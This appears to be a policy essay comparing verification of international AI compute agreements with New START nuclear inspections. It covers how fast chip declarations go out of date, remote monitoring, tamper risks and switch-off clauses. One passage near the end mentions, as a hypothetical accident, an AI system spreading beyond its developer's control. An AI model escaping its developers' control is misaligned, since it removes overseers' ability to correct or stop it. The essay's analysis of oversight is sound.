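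Some campaigners are more hopeful. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo writes that verification technology would let the two countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting one another. That might work, but the equipment would still need both governments' permission to operate.

### A baseline that ages in months

When inspections stop, the verifying side has to rely on its last good record. The record of Russian missiles stayed useful for years, but a record of AI chips might be out of date in less than a year.

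Suppose a country declares all its AI chips and the stock then doubles every *d* months. After *t* months the declaration covers

2^(−t/d)

of the stock. If the stock doubles every 12 months, a declaration that is six months old covers 2^(−0.5), or 71 per cent. The formula assumes that the country keeps all its old chips. If it has retired some, the old declaration covers even less of what is now running.

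The table applies this to three gaps from New START's history. The doubling times for chips are illustrative. The last column uses Kristensen and colleagues' estimates of Russia's deployed long-range warheads, which rose from 1,674 in 2023 to 1,796 in 2026. At that rate the number would double in about 30 years, though part of the rise reflects a changed assumption rather than new weapons.

| Age of the declaration | Chips doubling every 6 months | Chips doubling every 12 months | Chips doubling every 24 months | Russian warheads |
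|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (the time between New START declarations) | 50% | 71% | 84% | 99% |
| 29 months (from the pause of March 2020 to the refusal of August 2022) | 4% | 19% | 43% | 94% |
| 41 months (from the last declaration to the treaty's expiry) | 1% | 9% | 31% | 92% |

Even at the slowest growth rate in the table, a gap as long as the one before New START expired would leave more than two-thirds of the chips unrecorded. To keep the record at least 90 per cent complete, a country whose stock doubles every year would have to submit a new declaration about every eight weeks. For Russian warheads, a new declaration every four and a half years would meet the same standard.

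The fastest construction of a leading-edge data centre so far took about four months, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). A country could therefore build one between two New START-style declarations. Based on the same figure, Finke recommends requiring four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, so that other countries have time to respond. New START required three months' notice, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires twelve.

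Better software also lets developers do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen each year to a third of what it was the year before. If inspectors listed every group of 1,000 chips or more and the trend continued, a group of about 330 could train an equally capable model a year later, and a group of about 23 could do so after 41 months. Inspectors returning then would find the old list incomplete and its threshold far too high. The draft treaty would restrict research to slow this trend, but research is harder to inspect than a building.

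Satellites would reveal some of what an outdated declaration missed. Scher and colleagues write that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalent chips usually have a large footprint, visible electrical equipment and a distinctive heat signature. *How to Catch a GPU* cautions that the evidence that satellites can detect sites of about that size comes from a single analysis, and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. Satellites could not show which computations a known data centre was running.

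Production records would help more in an AI agreement than they did for missiles. If the stock of chips doubles every year, at least half of it is less than a year old, so a reliable count of chips leaving the factories would quickly become more valuable than the last inventory. The Americans could accept losing this kind of count at Votkinsk because Russia was building so few missiles, but an AI agreement would depend on it. Relatively few companies make advanced chips, which makes counting them more practical. However, a country with its own factories could stop sharing their records as abruptly as Russia stopped its notifications.

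### Planning for a pause

The 2020 pause suggests that any pause in inspections should have a fixed restart date. The case is stronger for AI because the baseline would go out of date so quickly that a pause could safely last only a few weeks or months.

The agreement would probably also need to let governments suspend checks in an emergency. Baker points out that START I let either side suspend almost all of its checks during an "operational dispersal", when it scattered its nuclear forces in a crisis so that they would survive an attack. The treaty didn't limit the number or length of dispersals, though both sides expected them to be rare. The militaries on both sides wanted this option, even in the most comprehensive nuclear inspection regime. A government at war might use its data centres for intelligence or targeting and want the same freedom. A narrowly worded clause would be safer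 than one as vague as New START's.

Neither a date nor a clause can make a government reopen its sites, so an agreement also needs a consequence for keeping them closed. The switch-off rule in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft could apply automatically to any site that stayed closed past its date, although this is an inference and not part of the draft. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options that they left out, including "killswitches" that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

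Requiring each government to switch off its own chips seems the better choice. A foreign power that held the switch could use it as a weapon in any dispute, including one about Taiwan or trade, and Baker and colleagues advise that tools that can also be used for enforcement should need several parties' approval. Finke adds that a government is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs. The duty depends on the government's willingness to obey it, but disobedience at a large site would be fairly visible.

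Remote monitoring is the best-developed answer to a pause in on-site inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as intrusive mainly during installation. It also describes a newer method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. The method reveals little else, which is useful during a pause but makes it hard to judge what the chip is doing.

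*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the line between a data centre and the outside world that would turn all the traffic into short digital fingerprints and record the time of each. The operator could later show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The device is meant for checking declared work generally, but it would also help if inspections were interrupted, because it would keep recording and verifiers could check the record when they returned. New START had no equivalent, so if American inspectors had returned in 2022, they could have counted the warheads on a missile that day but not established how many it had carried in 2021.

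The host can unplug the device, much as Iran removed the IAEA's cameras in 2022. Baker and colleagues note that a chip whose security can reveal tampering but not prevent it needs random inspections, so its records become less trustworthy the longer inspectors stay away. An agreement could reduce the risk of unplugging by treating a disconnected device as seriously as a closed site and immediately starting the countdown to the switch-off deadline.

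Nuclear test monitoring is a more encouraging precedent. An international network of about 300 sensor stations detects explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. Baker notes that the network operates even though its treaty has never taken effect, and that it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. It needs no access to the country being monitored, and if one host closed its stations, most of the others would keep working. Large data centres can be monitored from outside for heat and construction, but a forbidden training run produces no shock wave for distant sensors to detect.

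The remaining idea is to keep technical contacts separate from other disputes. Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between American and Chinese officials who work on AI, and an early stage in which the two countries notify each other before major training runs. The idea of putting these measures in a separate agreement is an inference from the nuclear record. The 1988 agreement on missile launch notices has outlived New START, whereas New START's own commission, which was equally technical, stopped meeting.

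Separation alone may not explain the difference, because launch notices also reveal very little. A competitor might learn something valuable about a company's plans from notice of a training run. A channel used only to report accidents, such as an AI system that has spread beyond its developer's control, would be more likely to last, but it would not keep a baseline up to date.

Remote records therefore look like the most useful of these measures, with an automatic switch-off to protect them. A hotline is the easiest to agree on but helps least with verification.

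### Why the nuclear comparison may mislead

There are serious reasons to think that missile inspections offer few lessons for agreements on AI. New START's inspectors visited military bases owned by the two governments that had signed the treaty. But private companies, which have customers, shareholders and trade secrets, own most of the chips that an American agreement would cover. A government would have to compel them to admit inspectors, and they could lobby or sue to prevent it.

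Missiles are also hard to duplicate, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them. Baker and colleagues propose to account for chips partly because software takes up so little space. But they acknowledge that there is "a large leap" from finding a data centre to knowing how its owner uses it. Counting warheads gave inspectors the information New START required, but counting 10,000 chips would not show whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

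Nuclear inspectors use physical measurements, such as neutron readings, that experts on both sides can confirm. AI has no comparable measurement that reveals a harmful system before it does harm, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly concludes that the IAEA's methods are better suited to measuring quantities of material than to assessing a machine's abilities.

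Secrets are also harder to protect in AI inspections. A cover over a warhead hid its design but still let inspectors count it. In AI, the model, data and code may be both what inspectors need to examine and what the company most wants to hide. Engineers are working on hardware that would run an agreed test on a secret model and release only the result, but Baker and colleagues expect attackers could defeat the current versions.

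These are good reasons to doubt that nuclear methods will transfer, but some are less new than they look. The IAEA has inspected commercial nuclear plants for decades, and Baker describes how countries without nuclear weapons feared that this would put their industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased that fear by accepting inspections of their own commercial plants. The American rejection of checks on biological weapons in 2001 is a less encouraging precedent. Wasil and colleagues attribute it to concerns that the checks would expose companies' proprietary information and miss hidden work. Critics of AI inspections could easily raise both objections.

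The differences between nuclear weapons and AI also affect what inspectors could find more than whether a government would let them in. Russia closed its bases to inspectors during a war in which the United States was arming Ukraine. That decision did not depend on warheads being easy to count or missile factories belonging to the state, and nothing about software would prevent a government from making the same decision over data centres. The nuclear record is therefore relevant to whether governments would admit inspectors, though it comes mostly from one pair of countries and a handful of breaks.

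Stronger fear might make governments hold on to inspections more firmly. Finke assumes that countries willing to limit AI would see it as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, and would accept burdens they would otherwise refuse. But the United States and Russia were guarding against nuclear war itself, and they still let the inspections lapse.

### Who has admitted outsiders so far

By December 2026 some AI developers had let outsiders test their models. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. Baker and colleagues describe an earlier pilot in which the institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran safety tests on hardware meant to keep each side's information confidential.

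Testing a model is very different from inspecting a country. A tester learns how one system behaves but cannot find out how many chips the company has or what else it is training. The developer gave this access to a body from a friendly country, and no treaty obliges it to do so again. No government appears to have let a rival's inspectors into its AI data centres or agreed to do so.

Tests like these could be a beginning on Baker's step-by-step view, because they give officials and companies experience of sharing secrets under agreed rules. But they have not yet dealt with the hardest part, which is letting in inspectors from a main adversary. The first American inspectors at Votkinsk in 1988 were working in the Soviet Union, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be Chinese inspectors at an American data centre or American inspectors at a Chinese one.
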